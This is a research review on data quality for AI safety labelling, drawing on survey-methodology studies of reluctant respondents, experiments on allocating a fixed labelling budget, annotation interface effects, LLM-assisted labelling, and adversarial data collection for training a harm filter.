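This helps to explain why Groves and Peytcheva (2008), who pooled earlier studies, found no direct relationship between response rates and bias, according to Olson, Feng and Witt (2008) in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality*. The relationship depended on the survey's design. *Late Responding in Web and Mail Surveys* (Laupper, Kaufmann and Reips, 2023) lists three features that Groves and Peytcheva identified as making a difference: whether the sponsor was a government body, whether people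 had dealt with the sponsor before, and whether an interviewer asked the questions.

Repeating the same kind of call may be especially unhelpful. In *Not All survey effort is equal* (2009), people who gave an interview after more than five calls did not differ significantly on any key variable from those who needed fewer. The paper notes that theories of nonresponse suggest using a different recruiting method for the extra effort. If the medicines team has already sent hospital pharmacists five emails during working hours, an evening phone call might reach people a sixth email would not.

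The reason someone is missing from a survey also matters. Heerwegh, Abts and Loosveldt measured the error in one key survey estimate and found that failure to contact people contributed 2.6 times as much as refusals did. That ratio could easily differ for other estimates or surveys. But in a survey like theirs, an organisation that spent its whole follow-up budget on persuading refusers would be addressing the smaller source of error.

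### The German employment records

*Nonresponse and measurement error in employment research* (Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann, 2010) is the study closest to the medicines team's question. It uses data from PASS, a German panel survey on work, welfare and poverty. The researchers could link answers about employment, benefits and income to administrative records, and they also knew the distribution of these variables in the whole sample. This let them calculate nonresponse bias and measurement error bias and track both as the number of contact attempts rose.

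More contact attempts reduced nonresponse bias. They also increased measurement error somewhat, but by less, so total bias fell overall. Total bias rose for one indicator because its two errors had been offsetting each other, as in the training-course example. Later papers sometimes report only this exception. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020), for instance, summarises the study as showing a net increase in total error, which was true only of that indicator.

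The records also revealed a difference in accuracy that the survey's own quality checks missed. IAB's *Nonresponse and Measurement Error in Employment Research*, a description of the project by the German institute that ran it, reports that internal quality indicators, such as the share of unanswered questions and of "don't know" answers, did not differ between people who were easy and hard to recruit. But measurement error was higher among people who were harder to contact or less likely to respond.

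Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann (2014), in *A note on mechanisms leading to lower data quality*, tested whether reluctant respondents make more errors because they are less motivated to think hard about their answers. For an important variable in the same kind of data, motivation explained only a small part of the decline in quality, and two other causes explained most of it.

One explanation for the higher error rate among late respondents was the composition of the sample. Suppose people with irregular jobs misreport their employment 20% of the time and everyone else does so 5% of the time. If irregular workers make up a fifth of the early respondents and half of the late ones, the error rate rises from 8% to 12.5%, even if being called six times makes no one less careful. The other explanation was recall. The survey organisation made the question harder for people it reached later, because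 they had to remember further back.

These explanations have different remedies. If late recruits lack motivation, that might justify better pay, closer checking or even giving up on them. If irregular workers find the question difficult, it needs rewriting for them, and excluding late recruits would leave out many of the people it is most important to survey. If the recall period is too long, the remedy is faster contact or a question about a more recent date.

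Offering more than one mode of interview may also help. Sakshaug, Beste and Trappmann tested this with linked records from the same panel in *Effects of mixing modes on nonresponse and measurement error*. Mixing modes reduced nonresponse bias and total bias, and had only small effects on measurement error. This result is more encouraging than the one for repeated calls under an unchanged procedure, although it comes from a single panel.

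Record checks have their own selection problem, because respondents may refuse to let researchers link their answers to official files, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. *An evaluation of panel nonresponse and linkage consent bias* (Sakshaug and Huber, 2016) examined another German panel, this one of employees. It found that the bias from missing consent fell when interviewers asked earlier refusers to reconsider, but that nonresponse bias grew over the same period. Official files can also contain mistakes, so a mismatch does not always mean that the respondent was wrong.

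### Skipped questions and false answers

Researchers can count skipped questions without official records, so they have published far more about them than about false answers. Olson and colleagues found 44 articles that compared the quality of data from people who were easy and hard to recruit. For 178 questions from only 15 of these articles, they could calculate how much more often the harder-to-recruit group gave no answer.

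Olson and colleagues compared the odds of skipping a question, meaning the number of people who skipped it divided by the number who answered it. The odds were about 2.4 times as high among people who agreed to take part at the second attempt as among those who agreed at the first (a log odds ratio of −0.86, with the first group's odds in the numerator). The gap was larger for people who had first refused than for those who had only needed more follow-up attempts, and largest for those who had told an interviewer they were not interested.

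| Harder-to-recruit group | Log-odds | Odds of skipping, compared with the easier group | Share who skip, if 5% of the easier group do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second wave, all types of effort | −0.86 | 2.4 times | 11% |
| Needed more follow-up attempts | −0.31 | 1.4 times | 7% |
| Refused at first or said "not interested" | −0.97 | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Said "not interested" | −1.76 | 5.8 times | 23% |

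The log-odds come from a draft for a 2008 workshop. The 2013 journal version is a qualitative review, which supports the direction of these findings but does not rest on a pooled figure. The draft gives a reason to think that −0.86 overstates the difference, which is that researchers seldom published figures for individual questions on which the later group did as well as the early one. Studies that counted blanks across all or most of a questionnaire found almost no difference in the average number between the two groups.

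Olson and colleagues found a smaller gap between reluctant and willing people on questions they judged burdensome (−0.61) than on the others (−0.83), though the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. If reluctant people simply lacked motivation, the gap should have been larger on the burdensome questions. Olson and colleagues suggest that a difficult question is difficult for everyone. For the medicines team, this would mean that willing pharmacists might struggle with the ambiguous conversations nearly as much as reluctant ones.

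How people first encounter the task also seems to matter. Among studies that measured effort by follow-up attempts, the gap was −0.50 in mail surveys, −0.14 in face-to-face surveys and −0.05 in telephone surveys. People can read all of a mailed questionnaire before deciding whether to take part, so those who return it at once are more likely to care about the topic. Annotators who can see sample items before accepting a job are in a similar position.

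False answers show a less regular pattern. Seven of the studies compared answers with records, on topics such as hospital visits, grades and voting. People who needed more follow-up attempts were less accurate in almost every comparison. People who had refused before agreeing were more accurate as often as they were less accurate, and only one of those 14 comparisons was statistically significant. So an initial refusal predicts more blanks but doesn't clearly predict more false answers. Blanks are also much easier to deal with, because an analyst can see them and ask somebody else.

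The findings are inconsistent partly because studies define "late" differently. Laupper and colleagues reviewed 74 samples, 22 from web surveys and 52 from mail surveys. One of the studies counted people as late after 30 days, another after two weeks, and a third only if they would not have answered without a follow-up. On average, 27% of respondents were late by their study's definition, with no difference between web and mail surveys.

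Laupper and colleagues also wanted to study whether late respondents gave worse data, but only a third of the samples came with any report on the quality of those respondents' data. That third may not represent the rest, because researchers who find no difference have less reason to report it, and some may never have checked.

### Reluctance and motivated misreporting

Bach and colleagues looked for motivated misreporting, in which people answer "no" to avoid follow-up questions. They used filter questions, such as "Did you buy any clothes last month?", where a "yes" leads to several more questions. Respondents can learn to avoid the follow-up questions when these come immediately after each "yes", but not when the survey asks all the filter questions first. A lower share of "yes" answers in the immediate format is therefore a sign of misreporting. Earlier comparisons with official records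 had confirmed that errors in the immediate format cause the difference.

The researchers used four datasets from two months of a Dutch web panel, an American face-to-face survey and a German telephone survey. They had randomly assigned respondents in each to the formats. The share of "yes" answers was lower in the immediate format in all four datasets. In the first Dutch dataset, for example, it was 37% against 43%. The difference was smallest in the American survey, perhaps because people are more honest with an interviewer in the room.

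They then estimated each person's chance of responding from information available for both respondents and nonrespondents, such as age, employment history and earlier contact attempts. Finally, they tested whether the difference between the two formats was larger among the quarter of respondents with the lowest estimated chance than among the quarter with the highest. Comparing the two groups' answers directly would have been misleading, because reluctant people may really buy fewer clothes.

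| Dataset | Average estimated chance of responding, reluctant quarter | Format difference, willing quarter | Additional difference, reluctant quarter (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web panel, April | 55% | −5.5 points | −1.8 (−4.8 to 1.3) |
| Dutch web panel, May | 55% | −6.4 points | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| US, face to face | 47% | −3.0 points | −0.2 (−10.8 to 10.4) |
| Germany, telephone | 20% | −3.3 points | +0.4 (−4.0 to 4.8) |

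None of the additional differences is statistically significant, and Bach and colleagues conclude that there is only limited evidence that reluctant people misreport more. However, the confidence intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors, include effects large enough to matter to a survey manager. The April figures are compatible with reluctant people misreporting nearly twice as much as willing ones. The American comparison includes only 152 people, so it can rule out very little.

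The Dutch respondents were also not very reluctant. They had already joined a long-running panel, and even the least willing quarter had an average estimated 55% chance of answering. The German telephone survey is a better test because the average for its reluctant quarter was only 20%. The estimate from that survey is slightly in the opposite direction, which is evidence against a large effect of reluctance but does not rule out a moderate one.

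Studies disagree on whether people who are less likely to respond also make more errors of other kinds. According to Bach and colleagues, earlier researchers found that such people misreported more about voting and under-reported abortions, but were no more likely to agree indiscriminately with statements or choose extreme answers. A 1963 study found that people who needed extensive follow-up misreported their hospital stays, but they also had to remember further back, the same problem as in the German employment data.

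Olson (2006) compared people's reports of how long and how often they had been married with official records. According to Bach and colleagues' summary, including people who were unlikely to respond slightly increased measurement error, but the reduction in nonresponse bias made up for it. This agrees with the main German result, although Olson studied a different subject and measured reluctance differently.

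*Nonresponse versus measurement error* (2012) compared people who answered the first round of a mail survey with those who answered later rounds. It measured several attitudes, each in more than one way, and separated the variation in answers into real differences in attitude, effects of how the question was asked, and random error. The two groups' answers did not differ systematically in reliability or validity. Without a record of the true answers, this method can't detect an error that shifts everyone's answer by the same amount, but it would probably have shown if one group was ticking boxes at random.

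These studies give little support to a general rule that people who need persuading to take part give inaccurate answers. Accuracy falls most clearly for questions about sensitive or long-past events, and needing many calls predicts inaccuracy better than an initial refusal does. Where researchers could compare nonresponse error and measurement error directly, including the late respondents usually improved the estimate.

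### From respondents to annotators

The finding about recall should matter least for labelling, because an annotator has the chatbot's reply on the screen and does not need to remember events from eighteen months ago. Longer recall accounted for part of the extra error in Germany, so reluctant annotators may lose less accuracy than reluctant respondents did.

Who is in each group is likely to matter more. If the medicines team's early volunteers are community pharmacists and its late recruits work in hospitals, the two groups will know different drugs. If the late recruits then made more errors on questions about cold remedies, this would reflect their experience, and the team could correct it by sending them conversations about hospital medicines. Excluding them as unmotivated would lose the expertise the team had worked hard to recruit.

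The medicines team can imitate a record check by giving every recruit the same golden questions and recording how many invitations each person needed and whether they refused at first. It should assign the remaining conversations at random, because otherwise late recruits may receive whatever the early ones avoided. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in error from 10% to 15%, the team would need roughly 680 answers to golden questions from each group, and more if a few people supply most of them. With 50 answers per group, finding no difference would be very weak evidence that the groups have similar error rates.

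Golden questions are a less independent check than official records, because their answers usually come from other annotators, whereas an employment agency keeps its files regardless of the survey. If only community pharmacists wrote the answers, a hospital pharmacist who disagreed with them might be right. When questions have no true answer, the team can't calculate measurement bias, but it can still check whether its annotators resemble its users.

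How much of the survey evidence applies also depends on how the team will use the labels. If it is estimating what share of replies are harmful, false positives can cancel false negatives, as they do in a survey. If it is training a filter, each wrong label is a wrong example, and a dataset with the correct share of harmful replies could still train the filter to block the wrong ones. The finding that total bias fell in Germany therefore supports recruiting reluctant people much more strongly for estimating a rate than for training a filter.

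None of these studies covers long, repetitive work. The Dutch panel's monthly questionnaires take about 15 to 30 minutes, whereas an annotator may work for weeks. If ten volunteers label 100 conversations each and one reluctant recruit labels 1,000, that recruit supplies half of the dataset. Someone who was careful for half an hour might not stay careful for the whole job, so the team should spread golden questions through the work and limit how many labels any one person supplies.

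Annotators could also learn motivated misreporting more easily over 1,000 conversations than respondents could over the 13 to 18 filter questions in these surveys. Where each "harmful" label needs a written reason, misreporting by willing annotators may be a bigger problem than any difference between them and reluctant ones. In the Dutch data, willing respondents gave about 6 percentage points fewer "yes" answers when each "yes" led immediately to extra questions. The team could copy the grouped format by collecting all the harmful-or-harmless judgements first and asking for reasons afterwards.

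For red-teaming, the survey evidence supports only the argument about coverage. A nurse who agrees to test the chatbot after several requests may try things enthusiasts would not think of, or may repeat what they have already tried. The team can compare her results with other testers', but it cannot separate the two biases in her error without a full list of failures.

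## Experiments with a fixed labelling budget

The medicines team could use its 1,000 labels on conversations drawn at random, on those its filter is least certain about, or on second opinions about labels it already has. Several experiments hold the number of labels constant and vary only which items receive them. In most of these, the researchers simulated the labelling with datasets that already had trusted labels, or several labels per item, instead of hiring annotators.

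### Uncertain items and unreliable labels

Uncertainty sampling sends annotators the conversations that the filter gives close to a 50% chance of being harmful, because labels for these can change what it blocks. A label for a conversation already rated at 99% usually changes nothing. But annotators may also find the uncertain conversations hard.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, distinguishes two ways uncertainty sampling could do harm. The first, which Uy calls exposure, is that it might collect a larger share of wrong labels. The second, location, is that wrong labels might do more damage near the filter's dividing line than elsewhere, even if they are no more common there. The team could address exposure by buying second opinions or asking a pharmacist, but if the problem is location, the rule for choosing conversations is at fault.

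Uy used three public datasets in which a model answers a yes/no question from a table of measurements: whether a breast tumour is malignant (569 cases), which of two classes a banknote belongs to (1,372), and whether a telescope recorded a gamma ray or background (19,020, a dataset called MAGIC). The model was logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the measurements. Every run started with 20 correct labels and added five at a time until it had 120, choosing the items either at random or by uncertainty sampling. Uy repeated each comparison with 100 random seeds, and within a seed both methods drew on the same pool of items and the same wrong labels.

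He made the wrong labels himself by flipping correct ones, at average rates from 0 to 30%. Under random noise, every label had the same chance of being flipped. Under difficulty-dependent noise, the chance for item i was

qᵢ = ρ + γ(dᵢ − d̄)

where ρ is the average noise rate, dᵢ is the item's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and d̄ is the average difficulty. Uy measured difficulty by how close a separate model's prediction came to 50%, and set γ so that no item's chance reached 45%. Suppose the average noise rate is 10% and the average difficulty is 0.2. An item with difficulty 0 then has a 2% chance of a wrong label, and an item with difficulty 1 has a 41.5% chance.

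With correct labels, uncertainty sampling did better on all three datasets. Uy averaged each method's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items) over all budgets from 20 to 120. The gain was 1.09 percentage points for MAGIC, 1.45 for banknotes and 1.77 for tumours. The gain was largest when labels were scarce. In a longer run on the tumour data, it peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.27 with 400. By then each method had labelled most of the roughly 455 cases in the pool, so their training data largely overlapped.

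On the tumour dataset, difficulty-dependent noise reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage over random sampling more than random noise did, with an additional loss of 0.84 to 1.26 points at six of the eight noise rates. Uy found no clear difference on the other two datasets. Averaged over the budgets, uncertainty sampling stayed ahead of random sampling on every dataset, even with 30% noise.

The tumour result could come from the number of wrong labels, their concentration on difficult items, or both, so Uy added a matched control. He measured what share of the labels collected by uncertainty sampling were wrong under difficulty-dependent noise, then reran uncertainty sampling with random noise at that rate. For example, if noise averaged 10% across the pool but 20% of the collected labels were wrong, the control flipped each label with 20% probability. The two runs had about the same number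 of wrong labels, but these clustered on difficult items only in the original run.

After correction for the number of tests, clustered errors did not do significantly more damage than scattered errors on any dataset at any noise rate, although they should have if location mattered. On MAGIC they did less damage at two noise rates, by 1.38 and 1.89 points, and the reason cannot be determined from this design. The control matched the share of wrong labels only on average and only at 120 labels, so location could still matter at smaller budgets.

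The choice of metric affected the result more than the noise did. With 120 correct labels on MAGIC, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points. But astronomers care most about keeping background events out. When Uy allowed only 1% of background events to pass as gamma rays, the model trained by uncertainty sampling had a gamma-ray detection rate 3.2 points lower than the model trained on random items. When Uy allowed 10%, the rate was 9.2 points lower. The medicines team would face the same issue if it could tolerate blocking only 1% of harmless replies. Labels near the 50% line may be of little use for setting a much stricter threshold, so the team should compare the two methods at the threshold it plans to use.

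The study is a single-author preprint that uses three small datasets, one simple model and artificial noise. The 45% cap is the most serious limitation for hard cases, because it excludes any item that annotators usually get wrong, such as a reply whose danger depends on a footnote about older patients. A model's uncertainty may also poorly predict what people find difficult.

### Passing disagreements to an expert

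Uy recommends repeated labels or an expert for uncertain items, but his experiment tests neither. The example from the majority-vote calculations suggests what an expert could add. In it, annotators were right 90% of the time on 60 conversations and 40% of the time on another 40, and five labels per conversation gave 72% accuracy.

Suppose instead that the team buys two labels for each conversation and asks a pharmacist only when they differ. The annotators will disagree on about 11 of the 60 easier conversations and 19 of the 40 misleading ones. If the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 82%, using 200 ordinary labels and 30 expert ones. Even if an expert label costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the total is no higher than the cost of five ordinary labels per conversation. But on about 14 of the misleading conversations, both annotators will give the same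 wrong answer, so the pharmacist won't see them.

Rules of thumb for finding hard examples to give to an expert often pick noisy, mislabelled or highly unusual ones, according to *Sparse Linear Bandits with Blocking Constraints* (Jain, Pal and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that experts score each item's difficulty as they label it, so that an algorithm can use the scores to choose what to label next.

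### New items, repeated labels or cleaning

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways of using a budget of 12,000 labels on training data for language models. One option was to label 12,000 items once each. Another was to label 4,000 items three times each and take the majority label. A third was to label 10,000 items once each, train a model on them, pick out the 1,000 labels most likely to be wrong, and collect two more labels for each of those items.

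The most consistent way to find suspect labels was to look for items where the model's prediction disagreed most strongly with the label. This has to be done before the model has trained long enough to memorise the mistakes. The datasets already had several labels per item, so the researchers simulated an annotator by drawing one at random. The table gives average scores over the models tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

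| Task | 12,000 items once | 4,000 items three times | 10,000 once, 1,000 rechecked | 12,000 items with reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Labelling every example three times gave worse results than labelling each one once, for every model on every task. Khetan and colleagues' theory predicts this when annotators are fairly accurate.

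The last column gives the scores with the dataset's reference label on all 12,000 items, regardless of budget. Using those labels would have added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so cleaning could add little on these tasks. It added between 0.1 and 0.7. The standard deviation between runs of the same method was about 0.5 on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on news questions, and each figure averages only three runs per model. No single gain in the table is therefore convincing, although the differences all favour cleaning.

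A second comparison gives better evidence that the choice of items matters. Using one of the models, the researchers rechecked 1,000 random items instead of the suspect ones. On sentiment, the score fell to 55.8, compared with 57.4 for targeted rechecking and 57.2 for no rechecking. The order was the same on the other three tasks. Rechecking random items lowered scores because the benefit of the corrections was smaller than the loss from labelling fewer new examples.

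Many of the suspect labels were obvious slips, such as one annotator's marking "I went on June 4th around 10:30" as having mixed sentiment. In the sentiment data, 57% of the labels this method flagged differed from the reference label, so roughly two-fifths of the rechecking went to labels that were already right.

Rechecking can also make labels worse. Suppose annotators are right only 40% of the time on a misleading conversation. Two more annotators will outvote the first 36% of the time if the first was right, but will correct the mistake only 16% of the time if the first was wrong. A filter trained mostly on ordinary conversations may well flag these items, because a correct "harmful" label on a reply that looks harmless resembles an error. The medicines team should send flagged labels of that kind to a pharmacist and use majority votes only for slips.

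Chen, Yu and Bowman found afterwards that rechecking 2,000 items out of 8,000 would have worked better than rechecking 1,000 out of 10,000. A team would have to use some of its labels to find its own best split.

### Repeated labels for ambiguous images

The case for repeated labels looks stronger in another paper. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) compares ten image datasets and 20 training methods, and concludes that one annotation per image is not enough. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, some images officially labelled "cat" look like cats to every annotator, while others look like cats to only 4% of them. In a dataset of pigs' tails graded by injury, on average only 65% of the labels for an image agreed with the majority.

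Much of the evidence from Schmarje and colleagues comes from larger budgets. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 69% as they went from labelling some of the images to labelling every image once. Collecting up to ten labels per image then raised it to only about 72%. They say this gain was smaller because additional labels mostly help with uncertain images.

For one training method, they also fixed the budget at an average of one label per image in the training and validation data. They compared labelling every image once with labelling half the images twice, a fifth five times, and a tenth ten times. Labelling every image once gave the best accuracy. However, accuracy depends only on the answer that a model rates most likely. Suppose 60% of annotators call a pig's tail injured. A model that gives "injured" a probability of 60% and a model that gives it 99% are equally accurate, but only the first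 reflects how annotators divide.

The researchers' main measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does distinguish them. For each possible answer, it multiplies the share of annotators who chose it by the logarithm of that share divided by the model's probability, and adds the results. For the model at 60%, the divergence is zero. For the model at 99%, it is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.18

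On this measure, collecting five or ten labels per image for fewer images worked better than collecting one label per image for more images. This was true only when the researchers trained the model on soft labels, which keep the proportions of the answers ("60% injured"). When they trained it on only the majority answer for each image, labelling more images was better.

Drawing boxes around objects is more expensive than choosing a category, and annotators can disagree about an object's location as well as its name. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023) divided budgets between labelling new images and relabelling old ones in two datasets, one of historical document pages and one of chest X-rays. Annotators mostly agreed on the documents. Radiologists agreed fairly well on the X-rays overall (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance),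 but only because most X-rays showed nothing to mark. Among those with at least one marked abnormality, agreement was 0.29. The table shows how well the model's boxes matched the reference boxes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | All labels on new images | Mostly or partly new images, some repeats | Every image labelled twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical documents, 1,922 annotated images | 42.7 | 41.9 to 42.4 | 41.1 |
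| Chest X-rays, 15,000 annotated images | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.5 |

Repeated labelling made results somewhat worse on the documents and made almost no difference on the X-rays. This fits the researchers' suggestion that repeated labels are more useful where annotators are inconsistent, but the differences for X-rays are far too small to establish it. The comparison also covers only two datasets, and their differences in subject, size or number of objects per image could explain the pattern instead.

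The choice of annotators had a larger effect. The researchers divided the annotators of the historical documents into four groups and left out one at a time. The model scored highest, at 44.1, without the group that had supplied 38% of the annotations. It scored between 42.4 and 43.1 without any one of the others. A manager could not have known beforehand which group to drop, which is a reason to give annotators a small trial before the main job.

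### One answer or a distribution of answers

Most of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from whether the goal was one answer per item or a distribution of answers. *Clean or Annotate*, the image accuracy figures and the bounding-box scores all compared models with one reference answer. On those measures, labelling new items usually did better than repeat labelling, or equally well. Repeat labelling did better when a model had to reproduce how annotators had divided, which one label per image records poorly. The medicines team should therefore spread its labels over many items to train a filter for doses above the leaflet's maximum. To predict how many users will find a reply condescending, it needs several labels per reply and should train on the proportions.

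Wrong labels do more harm in test sets than in training data. Tschirschwitz and colleagues paid for five expert annotations on each of 200 new test images, even though their experiments gave little reason to label training data more than once.

Teams do not always know beforehand whether a question has one answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that helps to find out. In its simpler version, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is

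label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true answer, βⱼ is error due to the item, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency (for example, a lack of medical knowledge) and σᵢⱼₜ is a passing lapse, such as one caused by tiredness. If five people label the same item and a team averages their answers, individual tendencies and lapses partly cancel, but βⱼ stays the same size. If one person labels the item five times, only the lapses cancel. So asking the same pharmacist twice will not reveal a gap in their knowledge.

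A second version of the model lets the true answer differ between annotators. Chew and colleagues provide a test of which version better fits a set of labels. They applied their approach to the dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators had explained their choices and later re-judged them. The medicines team could run a similar pilot in which several people label the same 100 conversations twice, some weeks apart. Labels that a person changes the second time are probably slips, but people who consistently disagree with each other may hold different views or know different things.

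### Screen layout, order and tiredness

All of these comparisons assume that a label would be the same however the team collected it. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned each of 917 annotators to one of five screen layouts and asked them to judge whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in every layout.

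| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All hate-speech questions, then all offensive-language questions | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All offensive-language questions, then all hate-speech questions | 59.0% | 31.8% |

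The tweets and definitions were the same in every layout, but the share labelled offensive varied by more than 7 percentage points. The single screen, which takes the fewest clicks, produced the fewest "yes" answers to both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect that most teams use this layout. Models trained on its labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other layouts. They were not the worst at recognising hate speech, so no layout was best for everything. Buying more labels from the same screen would not remove the layout's influence on them.

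The order of the questions mattered too. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they labelled 59.0% of them offensive if that question came in the first pass and 54.4% if it came in the second. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible reason why second-pass labels might be worse, but they did not test it. Annotators might also have learned to answer "no" because it was quicker. This complicates the earlier suggestion that the medicines team collect all its harmful-or-harmless judgements first and ask for reasons later, because people would be more tired when they gave their reasons.

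The items before a difficult one can also affect its label. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that a text seemed more objective after several very subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar findings for other tasks, including Beck and colleagues (2024) on hate speech and offensive language. Uncertainty sampling could create such sequences by sending annotators one doubtful conversation after another. After 50 borderline replies, a mildly harmful one might seem harmless, or annotators might become suspicious of everything. Mixing in ordinary conversations would give them a steadier basis for comparison. Giving each annotator a different random order would keep the effect from pushing everyone's labels in the same direction, although each person's labels would still depend on what came before.

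Asking annotators to think more can change their answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers prompted 60 people to draw on their own experience. This group gave higher harm ratings than a control group of 44 (an average of 3.12 compared with 2.78) and took longer (a median session of 51 minutes compared with 44). Their labels also varied more, with an average entropy of 2.05 bits per item compared with 1.88, which is roughly the difference between an even split over 4.1 options and one over 3.7. Part of this extra variety could be due to the larger group, since 20 labels per item will tend to show more of the possible answers than 15. There are no correct ratings to compare the averages against, so the higher ratings might mean that people recognised harms they would otherwise have missed, or that the prompt encouraged them to look for harm.

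### Suggestions from a model

A team can also try to save effort by having a language model suggest labels for people to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this approach with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text or as highlighted answers. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers accepted a theme if at least three chose it.

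Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions took an average of 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators. Some of the difference may be due to an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and were no more likely to fail simple checks of whether they had understood the task.

But the labels changed a great deal. Unaided annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 would have suggested, while those who saw the suggestions accepted 81% to 87%. When the interface highlighted the suggested themes in advance, all five annotators agreed on 38% of them, compared with 8% without help. Because the annotators had all seen the same suggestions, their agreement was no longer independent evidence that they were right.

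This also distorts evaluations. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the correct labels it found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The unaided labels were not necessarily more accurate, because people choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one that a suggestion may remind them of. But a developer who used the assisted labels as a reference would be partly comparing the model with itself.

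Text suggestions from GPT-4 also changed the conclusions about the conversations. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With the suggestions, annotators found 19, which made a rare motive look like one of the more common ones.

These annotators saw a suggestion for every excerpt, so the experiment does not test an arrangement that teams may prefer, in which a model labels the easy items alone and people label only the hard ones. In the earlier log of 900 easy conversations and 100 hard ones, annotators mislabelled 5.7% overall but 30% of the hard ones. If a model took over the easy conversations, the annotators' error rate would rise to 30% even if they were just as careful as before, and a manager who still expected 5.7% would blame them for the increase.

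Annotators would also lose the ordinary conversations that give them a basis for comparison, and nobody would notice when the model was confident but wrong about a conversation it had classed as easy. The medicines team could guard against both problems by mixing some randomly chosen easy conversations into the annotators' work, without showing the model's answer. The annotators' labels would show how often the model was wrong on easy conversations.

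## Experiments in which people write examples to defeat a model

The experiments so far all began with a pool of existing items. The medicines team's log may contain no example of the failures that worry it most, so it could instead pay people to write conversations that its filter gets wrong. Researchers call this adversarial data collection, and it usually has four steps:

1. A person writes an item and gives what they believe is the right label. For example, they write a reply about doubled doses and mark it "harmful".
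2. The model labels the item at once, and the writer sees the result.
3. If the model agrees with the writer, the writer changes the item or starts another. If it disagrees, the item counts as a failure of the model and often earns the writer a bonus.
4. Other people label the item without seeing the writer's label, to check that the model was really wrong.

The developers then train the model on the new items and may send the improved version back to the writers for another round. Some projects keep only the items that the model got wrong, while others keep everything that passes the check.

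### Checking that the model was wrong

When a writer and a model disagree about the label for an example, either one could be wrong. Suppose the model is right on 90% of examples and writers mislabel 5% of what they write. Out of 1,000 examples, writers label 950 correctly, and the model gets 95 of those wrong. Writers mislabel the other 50, and the model gets 45 of those right. The team therefore sees 140 apparent model failures, but the model was right in 32% of them.

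If the filter's accuracy improves to 98%, there are 19 real failures and 49 false ones, so the filter was right in 72% of its apparent failures. The writers are as careful as before, but their mistakes make up a larger share of the apparent failures because the better filter has fewer real ones.

A majority vote of three independent checkers who are each right 90% of the time would solve most of this problem, keeping about 18 of the 19 real failures and one or two of the 49 false ones. But if the items are so ambiguous that checkers are right only 60% of the time, the vote would keep about 12 real failures and 17 false ones.

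In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a filter to block story continuations in which a character is injured, and hired contractors to write injuries that it missed. Contractors could submit a text if the filter rated it safe and they believed it described an injury. Other labellers often disagreed, marking only 46% of the 1,492 texts in the resulting training set as describing an injury. In a later set of 4,904 texts, which contractors wrote with a software tool, the share was 62%.

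A strict check loses some good items too. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) kept an item if three checkers all agreed on its label. Otherwise, two more people labelled it, and at least four of the five had to agree. An item on which each checker is right 95% of the time has a 98% chance of passing with the correct label. If each checker is right 80% of the time, the chance is 76%. The rule therefore makes the dataset cleaner partly by discarding hard cases. It removed 37% of the items that people wrote against a regularly updated model, compared with 30% of those written with no model present.

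Some items have no answer. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, a 2025 paper on reading comprehension, two people tried to answer a question about each altered passage and could leave the answer blank if they thought the question was unanswerable. A third person settled disagreements.

### A randomised comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial questions make better training data than ordinary ones. Of the 984 online workers who took part, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to three groups. One tried to defeat BERT, an early language model; another tried to defeat ELECTRA, a similar model; and the third saw no model.

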